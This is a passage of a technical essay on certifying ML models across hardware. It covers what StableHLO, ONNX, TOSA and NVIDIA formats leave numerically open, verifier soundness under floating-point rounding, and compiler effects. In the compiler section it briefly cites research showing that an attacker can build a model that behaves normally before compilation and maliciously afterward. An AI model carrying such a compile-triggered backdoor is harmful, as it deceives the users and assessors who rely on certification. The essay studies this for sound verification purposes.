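An assessor who certifies a stored model relies on the stored form to define what the model computes. Several formats now serve the same purpose as the AS/400's program template. StableHLO, ONNX and TOSA describe a whole model as a graph of operators, while NVIDIA's Tile IR and PTX describe the smaller GPU programs that carry out those operators. All five specify which operations apply to which data, but they specify the numerical results much less tightly. TOSA does require exact results for integer operations.

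### One matrix multiplication

OpenXLA, an open-source compiler project, maintains StableHLO as a common language between training frameworks and compilers. OpenXLA's *StableHLO* lists JAX and PyTorch among the frameworks and XLA among the compilers. A StableHLO file stores a program in a compact binary encoding, and people can also read the program as text.

The example in OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* is a small image classifier. It flattens a 28-by-28-pixel image into a row of 784 numbers, multiplies the row by a grid of weights, adds a constant to each of the ten results and replaces negative results with zero. With clearer names for the values, the multiplication looks like this:

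```
%scores = "stablehlo.dot"(%pixels, %weights)
  : (tensor<1x784xf32>, tensor<784x10xf32>) -> tensor<1x10xf32>
```

Each name with a percent sign stands for an array, and `tensor<1x784xf32>` means one row of 784 single-precision numbers. The text fixes the operator, its inputs, the shapes and the number format. Each of the ten scores is a sum of 784 products.

The text does not fix the reduction order. OpenXLA requires the terms to stay in their original left-to-right sequence but allows each compiler to choose where to put the brackets. Of the five ways to bracket the earlier single-precision sum 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24, three give 2, one gives 1 and one gives 0. For 784 terms there are more than 10^466 ways, though with ordinary values the results usually differ only in the last few digits.

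The width of the accumulator, which holds the running total, is also open, as is the precision to which the chip rounds the inputs before multiplying. A developer can ask for DEFAULT, HIGH or HIGHEST precision, but OpenXLA acknowledges that it has not fully specified what these mean. A table that Danyluk, a developer working on XLA, posted to a mailing list shows single precision at all three settings for CPUs and older GPUs, and TF32, the shorter format with ten fraction bits, at some settings for other hardware. In JAX, a developer who chooses no setting gets the hardware's default.

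The text also doesn't specify whether the chip rounds after each multiplication or only after the addition that follows. The classifier does not use the exponential function, exp, but a language model uses it in every softmax. Chips usually approximate exp with a polynomial, which, as Valot and colleagues point out, is a sequence of rounded operations. StableHLO defines the operation only as "exp from IEEE-754", and the specification's entry for exp has no accuracy setting.

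OpenXLA now lets developers set the accumulator's width by attaching an algorithm to a multiplication. One such algorithm rounds the inputs to TF32, keeps the total in FP32 and forbids less precise accumulation along the way. If the chip does not support the chosen algorithm, the compiler should report an error instead of substituting another. This is useful for certification because a model that fails to run on a new chip is easier to notice than one that runs differently. However, specifying the algorithm does not fix the reduction order.

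The way a model is computed can vary even more if it is quantized, meaning its weights are compressed into small integers. Some chips convert the integers back to floating-point numbers before computing, and others work in integers throughout. OpenXLA leaves the choice to each implementation.

### Five years of "the same semantics"

In *StableHLO Compatibility*, OpenXLA promises that a file written by one version of the software has "the same semantics" when a version up to five years newer reads it. The promise also covers versions up to two years older, unless the file uses features added after the older version.

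In a note on the word "semantics", OpenXLA defers to the StableHLO specification for the definition and refers to a list of exclusions that includes numerical accuracy. The list explains that, for several operations, accuracy depends on the compiler and can change between versions of the same compiler. A file can therefore keep "the same semantics" while its outputs change, even on the same chip.

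OpenXLA's *StableHLO Compatibility RFC* (2022), which proposed the promise, already contained this exclusion in nearly the same words. The project first planned to offer one month of backward compatibility before version 1.0, then extended that to six months in March 2023. The promise now lasts five years, but it still does not cover numerical results. Both documents say this exclusion may change.

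OpenXLA's compatibility tests have the same limit. The project keeps sample files from every supported version and checks that reading them back produces a program with identical text. These tests do no arithmetic, although OpenXLA plans to add a reference implementation that would.

Five years is also short compared with the AS/400 line, whose customers could still convert System/38 programs after twenty years. The owner of a StableHLO model could keep it readable by converting it to a newer version every few years, but each conversion would produce a different file. A certificate that identified the model by a digest of the old file would not match the new one. As with the AS/400's digital signatures, someone would need another way to show that the new file describes the same computation.

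### ONNX and its operator sets

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a widely used format for moving models between frameworks. The Linux Foundation manages it, according to OMG's *Making Neural Networks Portable, and other opportunities for AI standards*. An ONNX file contains a graph, the weights, and the versions of the operator sets the graph uses, though large weights can go in a separate file.

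Once ONNX has published an operator as stable, that definition cannot change. Updated definitions go into later numbered operator sets. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports 149 additions and 217 updates across 18 sets. Each model lists the sets it needs, and software that runs the model must support every operator in those sets or reject the model. An old model therefore keeps its old definitions for as long as somebody supports them, but ONNX does not specify how long that support must last.

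ONNX treats a trained model as a function without memory, which should give the same output whenever it receives the same input. But its graph specification has no rule about rounding or how closely two implementations must agree. It defines some operators in terms of simpler ones, but software running the model may use its own optimized versions instead.

VNN-LIB is a standard language for writing down properties that a neural network should have. Each property file refers to a network stored in a separate file, usually in ONNX format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) notes that ONNX "currently lacks a formal semantics", meaning a mathematically precise definition of what each file computes. Two verification programs could therefore read the same property and network and still prove slightly different statements.

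### Descriptions for critical systems

An ambiguous description can cause larger differences than rounding. Gauffriau and colleagues compared how Keras and PyTorch pad an image before a pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each small block. Keras adds the extra cells only at the right and bottom, while PyTorch adds them on all sides.

Keras and PyTorch can give different results when they take the largest value from each block of two pixels in the row 9, 1, 2, 3, 4. Keras adds an empty cell at the end, forms the blocks (9, 1), (2, 3) and (4, empty), and returns 9, 3, 4. PyTorch, when set to pad by one cell, adds an empty cell at each end, forms (empty, 9), (1, 2) and (3, 4), ignores the leftover cell, and returns 9, 2, 4. Both results have three numbers, so a check of shapes would not catch the error. Gauffriau and colleagues found no direct way to convert one operation into the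 other, so an engineer has to write the padding as a separate step.

Gauffriau and colleagues chose the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF), from the standards body Khronos, over ONNX for their own description of models for aircraft. NNEF requires every parameter of an operation to be explicit, and its documentation defines almost all operations formally. It lacked a rule for when each instruction may run, so they added one using Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark the data that is ready. An instruction runs once each of its inputs has a token, and then puts tokens on its output. With this rule, they could show that a model split over several processors behaves like the original. The rule fixes the order between operators but not the order of additions inside one operator.

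A more recent effort, Safe ONNX (SONNX), aims to define a version of ONNX precise enough for safety-critical use. In the conference talk *SONNX*, Jenn (2026) described the limits of ONNX for certification and argued for a safety profile that does not diverge from the standard. Critical Software, a member of the working group, says the other members include Airbus, Thales and several research institutes. One offshoot, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, formally verifies a small set of operators.

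If SONNX succeeds, it should remove ambiguities like the padding one, and a certificate could then refer to a single mathematical function. That would be enough to certify a structural property. Bitwise identical outputs would also require the profile to fix the order and rounding of every operation, which would rule out many of the fast routines that chips use.

### TOSA's exact integers and error bounds

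The Tensor Operator Set Architecture (TOSA), from the chip designer Arm, specifies a small set of operators that many kinds of processor can implement. Its stated aim is consistent results across processors. ML Platform publishes it, and Arm licenses it only for products that implement it in full.

TOSA requires every compliant implementation to produce exactly the same result for each integer operation. This is practical because integer sums, like the payroll program's totals, are the same in any order. If a developer converts a model to integers and expresses it in TOSA's integer operators, its outputs are therefore bitwise identical on every compliant chip, and premise 1 holds in its strictest form. However, the certificate must cover the integer model, because the conversion changes the outputs.

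Floating-point results only have to stay within an error bound. For sums of products, a tester compares the chip's result with a double-precision calculation. If inputs, total and output are all in single precision, the largest permitted error is roughly the number of products, times the sum of their absolute values, times 2^−23. If the absolute values of the 784 products in one of the classifier's scores add up to 100, the permitted error is 784 × 100 × 2^−23, or about 0.0093.

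A second limit applies to all the outputs together and is much stricter in this example. If the absolute values add up to 100 for each of the ten scores, the typical (root-mean-square) error may be at most about 0.0002. Even so, two compliant chips could rank two scores in opposite orders if the scores are 0.0005 apart.

An explicit bound is more useful to an assessor than StableHLO's disclaimer, because a proof that a property survives any error up to the bound would cover every compliant chip. However, the test for sums uses data sets that the specification defines, and ML Platform warns that a chip can pass the conformance tests without being compliant. The precision requirements may also change as more companies test implementations. Support for BF16 and FP8, the formats most relevant to language models, is experimental and carries no promise of backward compatibility.

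The bounds have already changed to suit hardware. Arm (2024) recorded in September that an existing requirement was "too tight for BF16" and raised the minimum error allowance to 20 units in the last place, or 20 times the gap between neighbouring numbers. For BF16 values just above 1, this is about 0.16. A proof that relied on the earlier bound would not cover a chip that met only the later one.

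When the TOSA specification does not define the result for certain inputs, an implementation may return anything, but it must not write outside the arrays involved. The accuracy rules would not prevent such writes.

### Tile IR and PTX

NVIDIA maintains Tile IR for programs that work on tiles, or blocks of an array. Each file stores a program as bytecode, a compact form that a compiler or the GPU's driver translates for a particular chip. NVIDIA's *Stability* lists four chip families, from Ampere to Blackwell, that can run the same file.

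In Tile IR, only number formats are tied to particular GPU families. Its FP8 formats are supported on Hopper and Blackwell, and a four-bit format only on Blackwell. If a program uses a format that the chip lacks, the compiler must either report the problem or emulate the missing operations while keeping their specified meaning.

NVIDIA defines portability as moving a program to other hardware "with the same behavior", but it does not promise bitwise identical results across chips, software versions or configurations unless its documentation says otherwise. The guarantees for matrix multiplication are even weaker. Whether the compiler uses the matrix units depends on tile size, and different generations of those units may keep totals to different precision. On Hopper, a setting for FP8 multiplication trades accuracy for speed.

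NVIDIA promises that the same program gives the same matrix result on every run if the kind of chip and the software versions stay the same. The 2005 certificate similarly applied to an evaluated configuration. A certificate that relied on exact outputs could be based on this promise for one combination of chip and software, but a new driver or a new chip would void it. An assessor could not determine the new outputs by calculation alone, because no public document specifies the exact arithmetic of these matrix units.

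PTX is NVIDIA's older and lower-level format, a text language of instructions for an abstract GPU. The driver translates it for the GPU in the machine, so PTX is the closest of these formats in design to the MI. PTX written for an older GPU generally runs on newer ones, unless it targets the special features of one GPU family. For example, a program built for `sm_90a`, the target that includes Hopper's fastest matrix instructions, does not run on Blackwell.

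A PTX programmer can fix how a single addition rounds by giving the instruction a rounding mode, which makes the translator keep the addition separate. Without one, the translator may merge the addition with a multiplication, much as IBM's translator did under the Maf option. PTX does not specify the order of accumulation for floating-point matrix instructions.

### Compared with the Machine Interface

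| Form | Same on every conforming machine | Left to the translator or chip | How long old files work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | What each operation does, and which objects it accepts | Some floating-point rounding, and when threads see each other's changes | No fixed limit, but three mass conversions |
| StableHLO | Operators, shapes and number formats | Reduction order, exp, quantized arithmetic, and accumulator width unless the developer names an algorithm | Five years |
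| ONNX | Operators, shapes and number formats | Rounding, reduction order and choice of routine | While software supports the operator set |
| TOSA, integers | Every bit of the result | Nothing that affects the result | Until the next major version |
| TOSA, floating point | An error bound | Any result within the bound | Until the next major version, though bounds may change |
| Tile IR | Operations on tiles | Reduction order and internal precision | On platforms that support the same or a newer version |
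| PTX | Single operations with a stated rounding mode | Reduction order in matrix instructions | On newer GPUs, except code for one family |

The MI, like most of the model formats, left some floating-point details open, but IBM defined the MI, wrote the translator and designed the processors, so its engineers could settle unclear points among themselves. StableHLO, ONNX and TOSA connect frameworks, compilers and chips from many companies, which have only the specifications in common. NVIDIA controls every layer beneath Tile IR but still chose not to promise identical results, probably because such a promise would prevent it from using faster arithmetic in each new generation.

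The MI also specified more about security, and the 2005 evaluation could cite its rules about objects. An operator graph contains no users, permissions or pointers, so apart from TOSA's rule about writing outside arrays, the three graph formats give an assessor almost no basis for arguing that one customer's data is safe from another's.

### What the graph shows on any chip

An inspector can find what influences an output by tracing the graph backwards. In ONNX and StableHLO, each name receives its value in only one place, so the trace has a definite answer. In the classifier, the final result comes from the sum of the scores and the constants, the scores come from the pixels and the weights, and the pixels come from the image. Nothing else influences the result, whichever chip computes the graph and however it rounds.

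The method is conclusive only when it finds no path. If a path exists, the input may still have no effect, for instance because the model multiplies it by zero.

Shapes can also help show whether a model keeps customers' data separate. Suppose a server stacks several customers' texts into one array, with one customer per row. A general StableHLO multiplication lists the dimensions along which it sums, so an inspector can see whether it combines values from different rows. The inspector can check each operator in the graph without running the model. If none combines values from different rows, nothing in the graph lets one customer's text affect another's scores.

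Some features of the formats defeat such a search unless the inspector looks for them. StableHLO's `custom_call` operation names a routine but does not include its contents. Its programs can also read data from a stream outside the graph or draw random numbers by a method that may use hidden state. In ONNX, a weight that is also listed as an input is only a default, and the software may let whoever runs the model replace it. A certificate for a structural property should therefore either require that the graph contain none of these features or cover each one separately.

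The compiled program can have a different structure from the graph. Compilers merge operators, remove redundant ones and reuse memory, so a network with thirteen steps may run as five. The certificate should therefore describe what can influence the output rather than how many steps the chip performs.

A compiler could also add code for behavior that the graph does not define. The compiled program could copy each customer's text to another part of memory and still return exactly the scores that the graph defines. Another program could return a different digit whenever one rare pattern of pixels appears. This second program would violate the specification, but a tester who never tried that pattern would not find out. In both cases, the inspector's finding about the graph would still be correct.

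## Proofs about a model and the arithmetic they assume

Rounding cannot create a data path that a graph lacks, but it can change the scores and so change which one is highest. Premise 2 requires evidence about what the chip computes. Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real arithmetic, so they apply to the chip only if they allow for its rounding errors.

### What a verifier proves

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a property of a network holds for every input in a given set. The most common property is robustness, such as the earlier guarantee that no change of up to 0.1 in any pixel alters the digit that LeNet-5 outputs. For a handwritten 7, the verifier has to prove that the score for 7 stays above the other nine scores for every image within that limit. Testing cannot settle this, because even if each of the 1,024 pixels could take only three values, there would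 be more than 10^488 images.

The verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds.

Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range. Suppose a network has two inputs, x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, and each may change by up to 0.1. Then x lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and y between 0.3 and 0.5. Two neurons compute the scores for two classes, A = x + y and B = x − y. The lowest possible A is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the highest possible B is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Class A therefore leads by at least 0.4 for every permitted input.

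The true minimum is larger, because A − B equals 2y, which never falls below 0.6. The method missed this because it used x = 0.5 for one neuron and x = 0.7 for the other, although x can have only one value at a time. If each input could change by 0.25, the method would give a lower limit of −0.2 and the verifier would have to return "unknown", even though A would still lead by at least 0.3. Stronger verifiers, such as DeepPoly and CROWN, keep formulas in terms of the inputs, so x can cancel out. Others split the set of inputs into smaller parts and try to prove the claim for each part.

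The verifier's own arithmetic also rounds, so a sound verifier rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. This keeps the exact result inside the range.

### Exact outputs and deployed outputs

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its ranges contain the network's exact outputs, and practically sound if its ranges contain every output the deployed network can produce, given its number format, rounding rules and reduction order. If the reduction order varies between runs, the ranges must cover every possible result.

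Interval bound propagation has been proved practically sound if the deployment always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, format and rounding. If the deployment may add in any order, the guarantee provably fails, because for some inputs and some choice of order by the verifier, the computed range misses a result that the chip could return.

In the earlier single-precision sum, for example, every intermediate result of (1 + 1) + 2^24 − 2^24 is exact, so a verifier using this order gets a range containing only 2. A chip that adds the second 1 after 2^24 returns 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier had used the chip's order, rounding would have widened the range to 0 through 4, which covers both results.

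Verifying only the order that gives the lowest result requires finding that order, which may be hard. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always find it. They suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the deployed arithmetic, and tested eight verifiers on them in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed a change of precision. In three tests of reduction order, all ten passed the easiest, four passed the next and none passed the hardest. The result on the hardest test is weaker evidence about practice, because the behaviour did not appear in any of the eight combinations of hardware, software and batch size that they ran. The precision result is more worrying for portability,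 since a new chip may well use a different number format.

Jia and Rinard had already reported this problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They found images that a verifier had declared safe but that the network misclassified when run in PyTorch. They tried five ways of computing a convolution on ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and the rounding errors differed between them. They also pointed out that nobody had defined the network down to the last bit, so it was unclear which of the five the verifier should have described. This missing definition violates premise 1 as much as premise 2.

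Models that nobody has tampered with seem much less fragile. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for ordinary 8-bit images that would refute a proof for any of three image classifiers running in FP32, and found none at the usual limits on pixel changes. There were counterexamples among inputs with arbitrary pixel values, but only when the limit was about two millionths or less.

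The results were worse for models that Murray built to have large rounding errors. The search refuted the certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified test images on one of these models, and for 7.9 percent on another. These models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have raised suspicion. An assessor therefore needs a proof that includes the rounding, unless they trust the model's supplier, in which case they can reasonably expect FP32 rounding to be harmless in networks like these.

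Small discrepancies have also affected the field's main competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. The organisers therefore published a second set of scores that also accepted counterexamples within 0.000001 of breaking the property. By their counts for the main track, four of the tools gave 4,129 "proved" answers, and 51 of these changed from correct to incorrect under the second scoring, which means that those properties either failed or held by less than 0.000001.

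### How much margin a proof needs

Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every permitted input, the exact score of the chosen class exceeds every other score by at least m. Suppose also that each score on the chip is within e of its exact value for all those inputs. In the worst case, rounding lowers the highest score by e and raises a rival's score by e. The gap on the chip is then at least m − 2e, so the decision holds if

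**m > 2e**

In the two-neuron example, m is 0.4, and class A still wins if each score is off by less than 0.2. If m is at most 2e, the certificate is void on that chip, though the network may still choose the same class.

To find e, an assessor needs a limit on the rounding error of a long sum. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2^−24 for FP32 and 2^−8 for BF16. For a sum of n products whose absolute values add up to S, the standard limit is

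**e = ((1 + u)^n − 1) × S**

As Murray notes, this limit holds whatever order the chip uses to add the products. It can therefore cover a chip that nobody has designed yet, provided the chip rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number in the format and no result is too large or too small for the format.

For a score that is the sum of 4,096 products, with S = 1, e in FP32 is about 4,096 × 2^−24, or 0.00024. A proved margin of 0.01 is about twenty times 2e, so the proof carries over. It would also carry over to a chip that met only TOSA's first error limit, which is about twice as loose.

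If the chip keeps its running total in BF16, the same formula gives an e of about 8.6 million, which is useless as a limit because the exact score must lie between −1 and 1. The limit is far too pessimistic, but BF16 totals can still be badly wrong. Suppose each of the 4,096 products is 1/4,096, so the exact sum is 1. A chip that adds them one at a time reaches 1/16 after 256 products. Every later addition rounds back to 1/16, so the chip returns 1/16 instead of 1. If it added the products in pairs, then added those sums in pairs, and so on, it would return exactly 1.

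Software for language models usually avoids this problem by storing the inputs in a short format but adding up the products in a longer one. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this common practice. The table applies the same calculation to several arrangements, including FP16, a 16-bit format with ten fraction bits. It assumes that the proof already uses the weights as the chip stores them.

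| Arithmetic for the 4,096 products | e | 2e | Does a margin of 0.01 guarantee the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | 0.00024 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Inputs rounded to BF16, total in FP32 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | Yes, narrowly |
| The same, with the final score rounded to BF16 | 0.0081 | 0.016 | No |
| Total in FP16 | 6.4 | 13 | No |
| Total in BF16 | 8.6 million | 17 million | No |

Rounding only the final score to BF16 is enough to void this certificate. A compiler could introduce that step without changing the graph.

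These worst-case figures assume that all the errors push the same way. Errors tend to cancel if the chip rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) shows that the error limit under such rounding grows with the square root of n instead of n. For 4,096 products, the limit is roughly 64 times smaller when n × u is small. The corresponding figure for BF16 totals is still about 0.25, far too large for a margin of 0.01. The smaller limit also holds only with high probability, so it could support a statistical claim but not a proof for every input.

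### Errors across many layers

Each layer of a network receives the previous layer's rounding errors and adds its own. Murray limits the total error D with the rule

**D after a layer = a × (D before it) + b**

where b is the layer's new rounding error and a is the most that the layer can stretch an error it receives. Suppose b is 0.0001 in every layer. If a is 1, the error after ten layers is at most 0.001. If a is 2, the limit is about 0.1, and a margin of 0.01 is no longer enough. According to Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, worst-case limits of this kind grow exponentially with depth.

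Whether they stay useful therefore depends on how much the layers amplify errors, which training can control. Murray tested networks trained for robustness, including three image classifiers with eight to twelve hidden layers. For each test input, the certifier takes the decision margin on the chip and subtracts the largest reduction that permitted changes to the input could cause, along with two allowances for rounding, one for the original input and one for the changed inputs. It certifies the input if the result is still positive.

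| Task | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified in FP32, worst-case limits | Certified in FP32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
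| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

In the last column, measurements from extra FP64 runs replace some worst-case estimates. Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the task, because CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the permitted change and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses only 1.16 percentage points.

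Numerical precision affected these results more than network depth did. Accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of inputs certified in FP64, but in FP16 the method certified none. Murray also tested ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding. In its standard FP32 configuration, ERAN certified almost no inputs on four of the five image models.

Murray's argument doesn't require the original input and the changed inputs to be run on the same chip. The margin observed on the first chip only helps establish the size of the exact margin, and the allowance for the changed inputs covers any chip that follows the rounding rules. A certificate issued on one FP32 chip should therefore hold on another, even one with a different reduction order. The underlying mathematics covers all reduction orders, but Murray's machine-checked proof covers only one fixed order. Murray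 also leaves fused operators, hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work, although AI chips mostly use these.

An assessor could write these conditions into the certificate. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) states similar conditions for a specially constructed transformer block. Its error limit applies to matrix products computed in the recorded order, or by routines proved to meet the same limit. Reordered sums and reduced-precision products need a new analysis.

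For a full language model, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues derive a worst-case limit on error that depends on the size of the weights and on how fast the residual stream grows. The residual stream is the list of numbers to which each layer adds its result. They describe worst-case limits as conservative. Their experiments with GPT-2 examine how errors spread but do not certify any decisions.

Some decisions could not be guaranteed even with a much tighter limit. In the earlier example, where "have" leads "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 percent, the two scores differ by only about 0.0002. To guarantee that word, each score would have to be within 0.0001 of its exact value, but neighbouring BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart.

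### Integer models and known reduction orders

Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks that compute in integers, which avoids floating-point rounding. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which integers stand for fractions on a fixed scale and the rounding error has a known limit. As with TOSA's integer operators, the reduction order then doesn't affect the result, as long as the total fits. For example, the product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 2^14 in size, so 4,096 of them add up to at most 2^26, which fits in a 32-bit total.

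A proof about a model that uses only integer arithmetic holds on every chip that computes integers correctly, and even the smallest positive margin is enough. But the proof has to cover the integer model itself, and every step, including softmax, needs an exact integer definition. A model that stores its weights as integers but converts them back to floating-point numbers before multiplying does not qualify.

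Szász and colleagues recommend that verifiers follow the deployed reduction order, precision and rounding exactly. This works only if the deployment always uses the same order, and the resulting proof applies to one configuration. On a new chip, the owner would have to run the verifier again, much as AS/400 customers ran the translator again. This can be quick. Murray's certifier takes seconds to a few minutes to prepare each model and then at most 17 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Finding out the order is harder, because chip makers often do not publish what happens inside their matrix units. Murray's any-order limit does not require this information, but it certifies fewer inputs.

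*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes another approach, which is to write the network as a C program and verify that program. The C program can state the details that ONNX leaves open. The method has not scaled well so far. Murray reports that the largest networks in the paper's benchmark have 170,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that the tools solve few of the tasks. The C program also has to be compiled before it can run on the chip.

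### The size of model that verifiers can handle

The networks that researchers submitted to VNN-COMP 2025 ranged from synthetic test networks with as few as 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. The verifiers did not solve every task, and some tasks for the largest network allowed changes to only a single pixel, which is much easier to verify than changes to the whole image.

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The benchmark devoted to vision transformers contains two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and only two or three layers. Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's proposers kept the models small because of this difficulty.

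The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. Murray lists it among the many verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, so the margin condition is needed to extend its proofs to rounded arithmetic. An assessor can use the verifier to prove that the chosen class leads by more than 2e, rather than just that it leads. Any tool that accepts properties of this form can do that, but somebody still has to calculate e for the whole network.

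Methods like Murray's, which limit how fast the scores can change, now work on models with a billion parameters if the proof assumes exact arithmetic. The networks Murray certified with rounding included are far smaller. The smallest has 216,000 parameters, and the widest HIGGS network has about 4.2 million weights.

One VNN-COMP benchmark, safeNLP, covers chatbot safety. Its two networks have about 4,000 parameters each. One helps detect when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and the other handles medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark represents with 30 values. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the same class.

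The proof covers the small network but not the language model that produces its inputs. If that model rounds differently on a new chip, a sentence near the edge of the box could fall outside it, where the proof does not apply.

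## Whether the compiler preserves the certified behaviour

Murray's limit on rounding errors covers any reduction order, but only if the chip adds up the products that the graph specifies. Before the chip runs the graph, a compiler may merge several operators into one, precompute constants or drop a step it treats as redundant. Under premise 3, these changes must not affect the certified property, so how much the compiler has to preserve depends on that property.

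### Equal outputs, equal decisions

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines three strengths of preservation for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Each definition compares the model before and after compilation. The last column of the table applies these definitions to certificates.

| Strength | What has to match | A certificate that needs it |
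|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs | Every score, for every possible input | A promise of bitwise identical outputs |
| Equal decisions | The highest-scoring category, for every possible input | A proof of robustness, for the inputs it covers |
| Equal decisions on a sample | The highest-scoring category, for a finite set of inputs | An accuracy or refusal rate on that set |

Chen and colleagues consider it nearly impossible for an optimizing compiler to preserve a model's exact outputs, because optimizations change the order of floating-point operations. Testing cannot establish that the compiled model always makes the same decisions as the original, because there are far too many possible inputs. In practice, developers compare the decisions on a sample of inputs.

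That is enough for some certificates. If a certificate reports a classifier's accuracy on 10,000 test images and the compiled version classifies 6 of them differently, the accuracy can have changed by at most 0.06 percentage points.

All three definitions compare only outputs, so even the strictest would not rule out a compiled program that secretly copies users' text. A certificate for a structural property therefore needs separate evidence about the data paths in the compiled program.

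### Ordinary models before and after compilation

Chen and colleagues first tested three image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. They compiled each one separately with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, for both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, which gave 18 combinations. For each combination, they ran 100 random test images through the original and compiled versions.

The outputs differed in all 18 combinations, with a largest difference in each of between about 10^−12 and 10^−6, but the decisions always matched. Chen and colleagues concluded that the differences were too small to affect predictions. However, the sample was only 100 images, so even with no mismatches, up to about 3 percent of similar images could change category, at the 95 percent confidence level.

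A larger comparison in the same paper, using whole test sets and six ordinary classifiers, did find changes. It again used three compilers and two kinds of chip, and at least one decision changed in 22 of the 36 combinations. In the worst case, 6 in every 10,000 images changed category. Yet each classifier's accuracy varied by no more than 0.02 percentage points across the compilers and chips. Compiling a single-precision image classifier therefore seems to have very little effect on its measured accuracy, though it occasionally changes the decision on a particular image.

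### What merging two operators does to a number

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues compiled a model with only two operators. The first multiplies its input x by 0.1 and adds 0.3. The second subtracts 0.1 and divides by √1.0. TVM merged them into a single operator to save time and memory access:

**((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 becomes 0.1 × x + 0.2**

In exact arithmetic the two formulas are the same, and both give 0 at x = −2. But single precision cannot represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly. Evaluated step by step, the original formula gives 2^−27, or about 0.0000000075. The merged formula gives twice that if the compiler computes the new constant by subtracting 0.1 from 0.3 in single precision. If the compiler computes the constant more precisely and then rounds it, the result is exactly 0.

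The compiler is correct in all of these cases, because the graph doesn't specify when to round. Another version of the same compiler could therefore produce a different one of these numbers on the same chip.

### Inputs that change the decision

A difference of this size matters only when the two highest scores are almost equal. Chen and colleagues looked for inputs where this happens in the 100 most-downloaded models they could select from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They compiled each model with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and started their search from 100 ordinary photographs. For 31 models, they found inputs that the original and compiled versions put in different categories.

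These 31 models fail the test of equal decisions, at least with that compiler and GPU. The result does not show how often users would encounter such an input, because the search targeted near-ties. It also does not show that the other 69 models pass, since a different search might find failures in them.

Some of the disagreements persisted when the input changed. In one example, Chen and colleagues could replace 25,373 pixels with random values, and the two versions still disagreed at least 80 percent of the time. Further training did not remove the problem from three of their own classifiers. They also showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves normally before compilation and maliciously afterwards.

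A proof that meets the margin condition from the previous section rules out these near-ties if e covers the compiled program's rounding errors. A certificate based on sampled decisions does not rule them out.

### A compiler fault in service

Sometimes the compiler is wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* to explain why some answers from its Claude language models had become worse. Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the company said it had "strict equivalence standards" for these platforms.

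Two of the three faults concerned premise 5. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The other, a misconfiguration of TPU servers, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third fault was in XLA, the compiler that translated Claude's programs for TPUs. Language models often choose the next token from only the k most likely ones, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate version of this "top-k" step. On 25 August it deployed new code for choosing tokens, which triggered a dormant fault in how XLA compiled that step.

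Mismatched number formats were part of the problem. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but a compiler setting, on by default, allowed some operations to run in FP32. Operations that should have identified the same most likely token could therefore give different results, and the program sometimes dropped that token. Extra precision is normally harmless, but it caused this error because only part of the program used it.

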